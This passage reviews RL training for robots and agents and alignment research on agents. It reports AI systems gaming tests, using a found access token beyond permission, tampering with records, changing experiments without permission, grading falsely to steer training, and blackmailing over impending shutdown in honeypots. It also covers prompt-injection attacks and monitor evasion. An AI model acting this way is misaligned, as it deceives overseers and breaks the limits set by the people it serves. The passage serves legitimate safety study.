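*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train policies entirely inside a world model. In one example, the model predicts a successful grasp, but the real robot misses when it performs the same actions. GRPO then reinforces the actions that led to the false success, just as unrestricted training reinforced the mistakes of a conventional simulator.

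Such errors grow over an imagined attempt because the world model bases each new prediction on images it generated itself. They also grow during training because the policy starts choosing actions that are rare in the recordings. To limit the first problem, Jiang and colleagues always include the first real image in the model's input, so that the scene doesn't gradually change. They also start some imagined attempts just before the point where the policy usually fails, so the model has to predict only a few seconds to reach the important part. To limit the second, they collect new attempts by the improved policy partway through training and use them to update the world model.

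They tested the value of these new attempts on a benchmark that uses a conventional simulator in place of the real world. The table gives average success on two groups of tasks.

| Attempts used to train the world model | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

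A thousand more attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. The data for a learned simulator can therefore become stale, just as the policy's own training data can. During training, success inside the world model sometimes kept rising while success outside it lagged, until the update narrowed the gap.

For efficiency, Jiang and colleagues skipped this update on real robots. They trained the world model once, using attempts by several early versions of the policy so that the training data had some variety. The table compares how much real data each method used, but the tasks and robots differ, so the table can't be used to rank them.

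| Method and robot | Tasks | Demonstrations | Further real attempts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, robot hand | 8 | 890 | 0 | 37.8% | 89.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, Franka arm | 5 | 125 | 500 | 46.0% | 86.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 3 | 75 | 360 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 3 | 175 | 570 | 15.5% | 28.9% |

The Piper is a cheaper arm with less accurate position readings, and an earlier world-model method raised its success rate by only 3.4 points. With a better starting policy, the same training raised success from 34.4% to 56.7%. Folding a towel remained difficult, with 3 successes in 30 trials before training and 6 after, or 9 with the better policy.

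Jiang and colleagues' gains are harder to interpret than those of Guo and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues' starting policy had not trained on the successes among the 360 or 570 extra attempts. Training on those successes might have produced part of the improvement without any imagined attempts.

### Safety when dangerous failures are rare

The studies above measured whether robots completed their tasks. Yu and colleagues describe dangerous behaviour but don't report how often it occurred, and neither world-model study trained a policy to obey a separate safety limit. The discussion of such limits below is therefore inference.

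Suppose that one real attempt in 1,000 ends with the arm hitting a person's hand. There is a 61% chance that none of Guo and colleagues' 500 attempts would end that way, and an 89% chance that none of the 120 attempts at one of Jiang and colleagues' Franka tasks would. If the real attempts include no such accident, generating thousands of imagined attempts doesn't help, because the world model has no example to learn from.

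A developer might train a policy to maximise success while keeping the probability of an accident below some limit. If the world model never predicts an accident, every policy appears to meet the limit, and the training algorithm can choose the fastest one. This is a realistic concern, because the world model adapted only on demonstrations missed more than half of the ordinary failures. Pretraining on general videos might help a little, because they probably include falling cups and collisions. But these world models predict images, so they can't directly check a limit on something invisible, such as how hard the gripper squeezes.

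Careful supervision can make the shortage of failure data worse. An operator who takes control just before a collision protects the robot but also keeps the collision out of the data. If the attempt then succeeds, the value function may learn that near-collisions usually end well, because its training data includes the success that followed the rescue. Developers could reduce this problem by recording each rescue as a failure of the policy, even if the attempt eventually succeeds.

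Developers can also cause failures on purpose. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a method that makes objects slip or move out of place and then records how to recover. Its data cover such situations more densely than RECAP's, because severe failures are less common in a policy's ordinary attempts. This works only for accidents that people think of and can stage safely, perhaps with a padded dummy in place of a hand.

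A support constraint doesn't require examples of accidents. If the people giving demonstrations never moved the arm quickly near a hand, the trained policy will probably not produce that movement, and training in simulation can't easily add it. However, the constraint allows anything the policy can generate, which may include movements that nobody demonstrated. It also loosens as the demonstrations become more varied. Including deliberate misses and drops raised the success rate for cube pinching from 40% to 100%, but it also taught the policy how to miss and drop things. These mistakes are harmless with a cube, but a developer training a robot to handle knives or hot drinks would have to decide which ones to leave out of the demonstrations.

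## Long-horizon agents

A long-horizon agent works by alternating between writing text and using tools. It may search a codebase, edit a file, run the tests, read the error and try again dozens of times before it submits anything. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory, which is equivalent to a rollout. As with robots, much of the expense comes from outside the model.

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) measured this expense for a research agent, which answers hard questions by searching the web. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 50 steps took roughly a day, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. Search fees alone came to about $350. GRPO also produces bursts of searches, which can exceed the search provider's limits.

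The model has to read whatever its tools return. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a search agent whose trajectories averaged 62,000 tokens by the end of training. The agent wrote about 10,000 of those tokens, and most of the rest came from search results and web pages.

The agent usually gets a single score at the end of all this work. For the search agent, a judge model checks whether the final answer matches a known one. GRPO then gives every token the agent wrote in an attempt the same advantage, so a good search in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistakes.

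A crash can also be mistaken for a failure. If the sandbox breaks and the system scores the attempt as zero, the model learns to avoid actions that were fine. *K2-Horizon* therefore discards a whole GRPO group if any member crashes this way. If 1% of attempts crashed at random, that rule would discard 28% of the search agent's groups, which have 32 members, and 72% of the tool-use agent's, which have 128. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage, describes a rule that discards fewer groups. If more than half of a group is still valid, the system copies valid members until the group is full again. *K2-Horizon* doesn't keep the surviving attempts because crashes are more common in long or tool-heavy attempts, so the survivors are a skewed sample.

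### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In synchronous training, the update can't begin until the last attempt in the batch ends. Suppose 99% of attempts take nine minutes and 1% take an hour. A batch of 128 then has a 72% chance of including at least one slow attempt, and the average wait is about 46 minutes, although the average attempt takes less than ten. In a batch of 2,048, which the K2-Horizon team used for its agents, a slow attempt is almost certain.

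Asynchronous training lets generation continue while the model is updated on other machines. *LoongSage* (2026), a report on training software from Baidu, gives a speedup of up to 1.40 times over alternating between the two jobs on the same GPUs.

The K2-Horizon team used a cautious version of this for some of its models. While the trainer works on one batch, the other machines generate the next, and they pause when that batch is complete. Every attempt is at most one update old, but the machines still wait for the slowest attempt. For agents, the team removed the pause. When new weights arrive, the system interrupts each attempt between two model calls, preserves its sandbox, and continues it with the new version. One attempt may therefore contain a plan from version 20, edits from version 22 and a final answer from version 23.

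An attempt continues to age after it ends, because it may have to wait in a queue. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the two parts:

average staleness = (average number of updates between writing a token and finishing the attempt) + (number of updates while the finished attempt waits).

If version 10 writes half of the tokens, version 12 writes the other half, and the trainer uses the attempt at version 15, the first part is 1 and the second is 3.

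When jobs are long, it is hard to keep attempts from becoming outdated while they are being generated, but waiting in a queue can age them further for no benefit. This happens when attempts arrive faster than the trainer can use them. Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards the surplus. With a target of 128 attempts and 160 in the queue, for example, it aims to discard 20%. It mostly discards the attempts that have waited longest, but largely ignores the age of early tokens if the updated model assigns them about the same probability as before. Otherwise it would discard too many long attempts, which are often on hard problems.

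On maths problems, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Its accuracy was 18.7% higher than that of unfiltered asynchronous training after the same amount of time. Li and colleagues also found that allowing older data slowed early learning, most clearly at a maximum staleness of eight. Huang and colleagues kept training stable at a staleness of 128, but training can still be slow when it is stable.

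### Correcting for older versions

Most asynchronous methods correct for staleness with the same kind of probability ratio that OP-GRPO uses for stored clips, but apply it to each token. In K2-Horizon the weight is

w = min(π_trainer / π_rollout, C),

where π_trainer and π_rollout are the token's probabilities under the model in training and the version that wrote it, and the cap C is 2.0. The update multiplies the token's advantage by w.

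Suppose a test has just failed and the agent chooses, with a single token, whether to open the log file. The older version opened the log 10% of the time.

| Probability then | Probability now | Ratio | Weight with a cap of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, 10 of every 100 stored attempts open the log. With a weight of 1.5 they count as 15, which is how many the current model would produce. In the last row they should count as 40, but the cap reduces this to 20. This error is deliberate, because without the cap a token whose probability had risen from 0.1% to 5% would count 50 times, and a single attempt could dominate the update.

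*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these weights correct the actions but not the histories that led to them. For example, the old version might begin 80% of its attempts at fixing a bug by guessing the cause, while the current model guesses 20% of the time and otherwise reads the documentation first. The weight on the first decision accounts for this change, but 80% of the later tokens still come after a guess, and the weights on those tokens can't change that. The model is therefore trained mostly on recovering from bad guesses and little on using the documentation.

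An exact correction would also multiply every later token by 0.25 in the attempts that began with a guess, and by 4 in the others. Each further decision would add another factor. A hundred factors of 1.05 multiply to 131, and a hundred factors of 0.95 to 0.006, so a few attempts would decide the whole update. Hu and colleagues accept the uncorrected histories and bound the resulting error by

2A × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)².

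Here εₜ is the largest share of probability by which the two versions can differ in choosing token t, and A is the largest advantage any token can have. If every εₜ is 0.1%, the bound is 2% of A for 100 tokens and 200% of A for 1,000. The bound grows with the square of the length, as compounding mistakes do in imitation learning, so this correction is least reliable for an agent's long attempts.

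### Which old attempts to discard

*K2-Horizon* discards an attempt if any of its tokens is more than five updates old. Upstage's system keeps more by accepting an attempt if a large enough share of its tokens is within an age limit, and excluding the older tokens from the update.

The two rules differ most on the longest jobs. In the GLM-5.2 run, an attempt that used its full hour would span about 14 updates, and the K2-Horizon rule would discard all of it. With the same five-update limit, Upstage's rule could still use about 40% of the tokens if the agent wrote at a steady rate and the required share was low enough. But those tokens follow a beginning written by an older version of the model, which the current model might never write. The K2-Horizon rule avoids the worst cases of this, but it risks losing the attempts at the hardest jobs and training the model mainly on jobs it finishes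 quickly.

Upstage also guards against a bias towards short attempts at the start of training. Only those have finished by then, so the model could learn a false connection between brevity and success. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes generating several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, sorting them by length, and drawing one from each range of lengths. Within a range, the system takes the oldest attempt first so that it is used before it expires.

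Hu and colleagues compared discarding whole attempts with excluding individual tokens, although they measured how far probabilities had changed instead of counting updates. For a token whose probability was p and is now q, their measure is

d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the log file whose probability rose from 10% to 15%, d is about 0.011. They averaged d over each attempt and discarded the whole attempt if the average exceeded a limit, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 in their experiments. Most tokens' probabilities change much less than this, so a limit of 0.003 rejected only 0.13% of attempts in one run.

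A small maths model trained stably for 2,160 updates with a limit of 0.001. When Hu and colleagues applied the same limit to individual tokens, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3% by update 1,237. This is a reason for caution about Upstage's rule, but it doesn't test the rule directly, because Hu and colleagues removed tokens scattered through the text, whereas Upstage removes an old beginning.

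The K2-Horizon agents improved, though by less than their training scores suggest. The office-work agent raised its average task score from 69.3% to 80.3%. The score it trained on, which included penalties for faulty tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, so about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties. The search agent's average rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this excludes attempts that ran out of space, whose share grew from 14.3% to 22.4%. If those attempts count as zero, the average rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

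### One attempt per task

Even in an asynchronous system, GRPO can't compute a finished attempt's advantage until the rest of its group finishes. If 1% of attempts are slow, about 8% of groups of eight include at least one slow attempt. As with robots, the developer also can't reset a live service or a real customer for each attempt in the group.

Hu and colleagues' method, FlashREINFORCE, makes one attempt at each task and subtracts the batch's average score from the attempt's score to get its advantage. If 32 of 128 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The advantages add up to 24 for the successes and −24 for the failures. These totals balance only if every attempt has the same total weight. If every token had the same weight and failures were twice as long as successes, the failures would count twice as much, and the model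 would mostly learn what to avoid.

The table shows what happened when Hu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. All three experiments used maths problems, and the model could use Python in the first two but had no tools in the third.

| Part of the method | Replacement | Result of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures both count | Only successes count | Tool use stopped; accuracy was 9.8% instead of 36.2% |
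| Equal weight for every attempt | Equal weight for every token | Answers cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates |
| Discard attempts whose probabilities have changed too much | Keep them all | Accuracy was 30.6% instead of 33.7% after about 5,900 updates |

In the most careful comparison, Hu and colleagues tried either 128 problems once each or 32 problems four times each, with the same loss, data and staleness. The two runs stayed within half a point of each other on average, so using one attempt per task instead of four made little or no difference to accuracy.

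FlashREINFORCE shows larger gains over ordinary GRPO. In training with Python, the GRPO model stopped calling the tool within about 200 updates. By update 600, its accuracy was 30.3%, while the FlashREINFORCE model had 37.0% accuracy and made 3.25 calls per attempt. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, FlashREINFORCE succeeded in 96.5% of unfamiliar rooms, compared with 86.3% for the best published result cited by Hu and colleagues. Much of this advantage probably comes from the loss and the filter, since the careful comparison showed almost no difference between single attempts and groups.

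*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one attempt per task, but trains a value model to predict the final score from each point in the attempt. If the prediction rises after the agent opens a log, that step gets credit even though the only reward comes at the end. The value model updates twice for every update of the policy, and its estimates skip the text that tools return, because the agent didn't write it.

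The training method SAO raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 23.0% to 29.8%. GRPO with the same correction for staleness reached 27.0%. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates on the maths tasks used for most of the comparisons. The developers of GLM-5.2 adopted SAO for its agent training.

SAO excludes individual tokens whose probabilities have changed too much, the practice that failed for Hu and colleagues. SAO trained stably for about 1,000 updates, but Hu and colleagues' run didn't collapse until near update 1,200. The models and limits differ, so SAO may stay stable for longer, but 1,000 updates are too few to tell.

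### Using each rollout more than once

A developer can also generate fewer rollouts by using the same ones for several updates. *REVO* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems with on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes an answer and a larger teacher gives its own probabilities for each token. Upstage used on-policy distillation to combine twelve specialised models into one, but did not reuse rollouts.

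REVO makes ten updates with each batch. Before each update, the current small model generates 16 possible next tokens at every point in the stored answers, and the teacher scores them. These tokens are therefore always on-policy, although the text before them is not. To correct for that older text, REVO uses the geometric mean of the earlier ratios instead of their product, with a cap of 4. A hundred ratios of 1.05 then give a weight of 1.05 instead of 131. Using the mean makes the correction more stable but no longer exact. REVO also gives three times as much weight to points where the gap between the two models varies a lot across possible tokens, since the small model has more to learn there.

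The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Rollouts | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 1,600 | 50 | 25.6% |
| Ordinary distillation, longer run | 6,400 | 200 | 27.3% |
| Ten updates per batch, no correction | 1,600 | 500 | 25.3% |
| REVO | 1,600 | 500 | 29.6% |

Reusing rollouts without a correction brought no improvement. With a quarter of the rollouts, REVO did better than ordinary distillation, but it needed two and a half times as many updates. By this count, it saves time only if generating a batch takes more than twice as long as one update, and the teacher's extra scoring raises that threshold. Agents' rollouts are often slow enough to meet this condition. Increasing the number of updates per batch from 10 to 50 sped up early learning but didn't improve the final accuracy.

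REVO would be harder to use with an agent that learns from task rewards. A teacher can score any next token immediately, but if the model proposes a different command, that command has to be run to find out what happens, because the stored attempt contains only the result of the original command.

### Training on stored attempts

Zhou and colleagues tried to do without rollouts during training. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 33,000 successful trajectories, mostly from stronger models that searched the live web. The fine-tuned model then attempted each question in a set several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the best two attempts with the worst two produced up to four preference pairs per question, and about 21,000 in total. Finally, they trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

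The pairs came from the model's own attempts, so they were on-policy when DPO began. Zhou and colleagues report zero search fees for training, but this figure excludes the cost of collecting the data. In a sample of their questions, a strong model averaged 11.2 tool calls per question. If the 33,000 trajectories were similar, collecting them took about 370,000 calls. Other developers therefore save the most, because they can use the published data without repeating those searches.

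The table compares the result, OffSeeker, with research agents trained online. GAIA tests general assistants, and BrowseComp tests whether agents can locate hard-to-find facts on the web. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Last stage of training | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
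| WebExplorer-8B | Online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| WebSailor-32B | Online | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | Online | 70.9 | 46.7 | 43.4 |

OffSeeker beat the much larger WebSailor-32B on both versions of BrowseComp. OffSeeker and WebExplorer, a model of the same size, each won three of six benchmarks. OffSeeker scored far below the best online systems. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the systems also differ in data and, in some cases, model size.

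WebSailor-v2 gives a better idea of what online training can add, because its scores are reported both before and after that training. Its score on the Chinese BrowseComp rose by 15.8 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4. But DeepDive-9B, another agent in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, fell from 15.7% to 15.1% on the same benchmark after online training. The evidence supports offline training as a cheap way to produce a competent small agent, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that online training is unnecessary.

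An agent can also learn from stored demonstrations what it did not learn from online practice. The K2-Horizon team tracked the largest model's behaviour on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a live command-line session. Before reinforcement learning, the agent got stuck in 12.9% of attempts, interrupting or killing commands for five or more turns in a row. Reinforcement learning reduced this only to 11.6%, and fine-tuning on demonstrations then brought it below 1%.

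The reinforcement learning hadn't included this kind of session. In the new demonstrations, when the screen hadn't changed, the agent chose to wait 70.1% of the time, and the final model learned to do the same. The agent solved 37.8% of tasks before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after it, and 70.2% after fine-tuning. It seems to have benefited from both on-policy and off-policy data, as Zhao and colleagues would expect.

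### Simulated users and tools

Developers can also replace parts of the environment. For K2-Horizon's tool-use agent, a language model played the customer, answering the agent's questions and supplying more details as the conversation went on. The agent's tool calls changed a copy of a real database. The reward combined automatic checks of the final database with a language model's judgement. Upstage also used simulated users, who revealed what they wanted gradually and sometimes withheld the details needed to confirm their identity. Some of its other tasks used simulated tools.

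A simulated customer is available at any hour and can start the same conversation as often as GRPO requires. The real database still determines whether a booking succeeds. If a model simulated the database, it could accept a request that the real system would reject, and training would reinforce the mistake, as it did with imagined grasps. Both reports describe simulation as one part of a larger recipe, so the final scores don't show how well simulated practice replaces real interaction.

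### Measuring unwanted behaviour

The results so far mostly measure task success. An agent can pass a task's final check by cheating, and a filter that keeps only successful attempts would then save that attempt as a good example. *K2-Horizon* used another language model to audit the 500 successful attempts behind its Terminal-Bench score. That model classed 24 of them (4.8%) as reward hacking. In eight, the agent read the expected answer from the task's set-up files, and in two it manipulated the tests. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

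In one of these attempts, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then used a GitHub access token it found in its sandbox to locate the published solution. Something similar had happened during the project itself, when the team put a GitHub token into its sandboxes to allow more downloads. By mistake, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks.

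The same team tested the final model on 254 harmful tasks with tools, and it gave no meaningful help in 58.3% of them. It did worse on the 40 tasks that hid the harmful instruction in a web page, file or tool output, where 62.5% of attempts ended in harmful assistance or unsafe tool use. In ordinary conversation, the model scored 97.6% for refusing harmful requests, so its refusals carried over only partly to tool use. None of the agents' reinforcement learning was aimed at refusing harmful tasks.

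These tests can't separate the effect of stale data from the effects of the tasks, the rewards or the later fine-tuning. To measure the effect of staleness, a developer would have to train the same agent with different staleness limits and give each version the same safety tests.

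## Alignment data for agents written as chats and documents

An agent's rollout needs a sandbox, working tools and sometimes an hour of waiting. A written conversation or story needs none of these, so text would be a much cheaper way to teach agents safe behaviour if the lessons carried over to tool use. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the K2-Horizon model's refusals carried over only partly from conversation to tool use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested the idea directly.

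### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

In 2025, Anthropic reported how models from several companies behaved as agents in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, the agent reads emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a chance to misbehave.

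*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for such behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left out situations of this kind. The researchers now think the third explanation is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tool calls.

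They say only that chat data had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, which suggests that the training hadn't kept up with how people used them. They don't say that the expense of agent rollouts caused this gap.

They argue that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which included many stories about badly behaved AIs. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misbehaviour in a model without the new data, which would be surprising if the existing training were rewarding misbehaviour.

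Researchers have found a similar gap between words and actions in other models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. They counted 219 such cases even when the models' instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes settings in which models acted unsafely on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

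Training on text can still narrow this gap. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained three open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful tool calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. The wide range suggests that developers can't assume how much refusal training will carry over to tool calls, though each result comes from a single training run.

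### Which conversations helped

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training data that resembled the test. They used Claude to write scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved properly, and trained Sonnet 4 to reproduce them. Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned acts fell only from 22% to 15% across honeypots for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

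They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instructions before training so the model would learn to respond this way without being told. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the earlier ones, which had tended to ignore the unethical option. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%.

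Another data set contained no agents at all. In these chats, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Kutasov and colleagues produced them in four main steps, using Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have:

1. Claude takes a section of the constitution and invents a dilemma to which it applies.
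2. Claude writes the user's message and revises it to sound more natural.
3. Claude answers with instructions to follow the constitution, which the developers later delete.
4. A separate instance of Claude rereads the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

| Data used to train Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
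| Agent scenarios, answered under added instructions | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues report that the rate for the advice chats was 19% without the final rewrite, 19 times as high as with it, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full process. Without the revision of the user's message, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

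Three million tokens is very little text, about as much as 48 of the K2-Horizon search agent's trajectories. However, the drafts and rewrites add to the cost of producing the advice chats.

### Edited answers and the model's own

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learned more from high-quality responses than from generic on-policy ones, even when both showed the right action. This is evidence that on-policy data isn't always better. It fits Sun and colleagues' results for weak models, since a model that rarely explains why blackmail is wrong can't generate many good explanations to train on.

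But the experiment didn't compare edited answers with full on-policy reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4 already behaved properly in 78% of the honeypots. If it did about as well in the training scenarios, the filtered transcripts mostly repeated what it already did and left out its failures, which GRPO would have made less probable. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it let them try many data sets quickly, and they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards.

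It is also unclear whether the reasons made the difference. Rewriting an answer can change its tone, its advice and how carefully it treats the facts, as well as its explanation. The experiment shows that rewriting had a large effect, but not which of these changes caused it.

The advice chats changed what the model did with tools, even though they had a different format from the honeypots and put the user, not the AI, in the difficult position. Developers may therefore be able to improve agent behaviour without agent rollouts. However, training on scenarios much closer to the test could lower the score without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But that score was a poor guide to its behaviour in situations far from the training, where it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which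 Anthropic had not trained on such honeypots.

The advice chats did better on this point, because the model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. But they weren't wholly independent of the honeypots. The team generated them by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour they were worried about, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The chats were very different from the test in format but fairly close in subject, so they are weaker evidence about problems that nobody has identified yet.

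### Documents, stories and unused tools

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on text that resembles its pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about its constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model, which has only been pretrained, on these, then on a small set of ordinary chats.

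Training on a varied set of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. These figures can't be compared directly with the 22% and 1% for Sonnet 4, because these experiments started with a less trained model and tested only for blackmail.

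Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were specifically about blackmail. They described how the AI reached its decisions, set boundaries and dealt with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details matter, or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

They also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with the same information. The documents taught the facts better than the chats did. Their explanation is that models learn facts mainly from pretraining text, while chats may teach the assistant to state such things whether or not it has learned that they are true.

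In a much simpler change, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to existing chat environments for harmlessness training. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer it. Honeypot scores then improved faster during reinforcement learning. The paper calls this gain substantial in its introduction and small but significant in its results. The researchers also made the system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, longer and more varied, so the improvement can't be credited to the tool definitions alone.

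### What later reinforcement learning did

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning after this kind of training, which could erase its effects. Kutasov and colleagues tested four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on constitutional documents, and two of those had trained on further high-quality chats as well. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. The advantage from the documents and chats persisted, and alignment continued to improve.

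That is a favourable test, because the later rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the opposite case. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. They then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

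Like the original, the model still learned to cheat on held-out coding tasks, with its cheating rate rising from 3% to 38% on one test. Continuing to reward it for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. It did cheat less than the original on short writing tasks, so the earlier training still had some effect. But automated monitors caught a smaller share of its cheating on the coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

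Khursheed and colleagues also found less transfer to agents, even before any training that rewarded cheating. At that stage, two of their three constitution-trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model on Anthropic's agent scenarios, and the third did so about as often. The three constitutions contained the same rules but gave different reasons for them, or none, and this made little difference. However, the only substantive reason they tried was that good behaviour serves American interests, so this is a weak test of whether a thoughtful ethical explanation helps.

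Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs can also spread good behaviour beyond the training tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data. Training on written examples is therefore not the only method that transfers broadly, and a developer with the time and budget for fresh rollouts has reason to use both.

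### New failures in summer 2026

Anthropic has used the new methods on every production Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original agent honeypots. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then searched for other failures in simulated workplaces, where an automated auditor played the people and tools. They found four:

- An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and changes it without permission.
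- An agent helps a company founder hide a suspicious payment.
- An agent that believes its employer is misreporting a safety result coaches an employee to disclose confidential information.
- A model that grades transcripts gives false labels to influence how other models are trained.

The table gives the number of runs out of 20 for the first three scenarios. The disclosure column counts only leaks by the model itself, because Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated measure of coaching. The last column gives the share of 90 grading calls that returned the wrong label.

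| Model | Changed the experiment | Tampered with records | Disclosed information | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1.1% |

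The Claude models always told the team when they had changed the experiment, whereas Gemini hid the change in 11 of its 19 cases. Most Claude models also tampered with records less often than GPT-5.5. But Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios against particular models, including Opus 4.5, so the table is not a fair ranking. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that misbehaves 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of showing no failures.

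In the grading task, the model read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with mass surveillance or with distressing other AIs. It had to judge whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was no. In the prompt, Lynch and colleagues said that transcripts with this answer would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models. When they reversed that consequence but kept the same transcripts and correct answers, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Even with an option to decline, the Claude models gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls under the original prompt.

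In several of these failures, the model appealed to ethics in its reasoning, not to its own survival. Training a model to reason about ethics may reduce blackmail without teaching it when to leave a decision to others. It might even make some unauthorised actions more likely, but nobody has tested this by running the same scenarios on models with and without the constitutional data. Anthropic also uses Claude to filter and rewrite that data, so a grader that gives false labels to protect certain values could skew the examples without the developers noticing.

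Low rates of misbehaviour in simulated tests may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Whether the method works elsewhere

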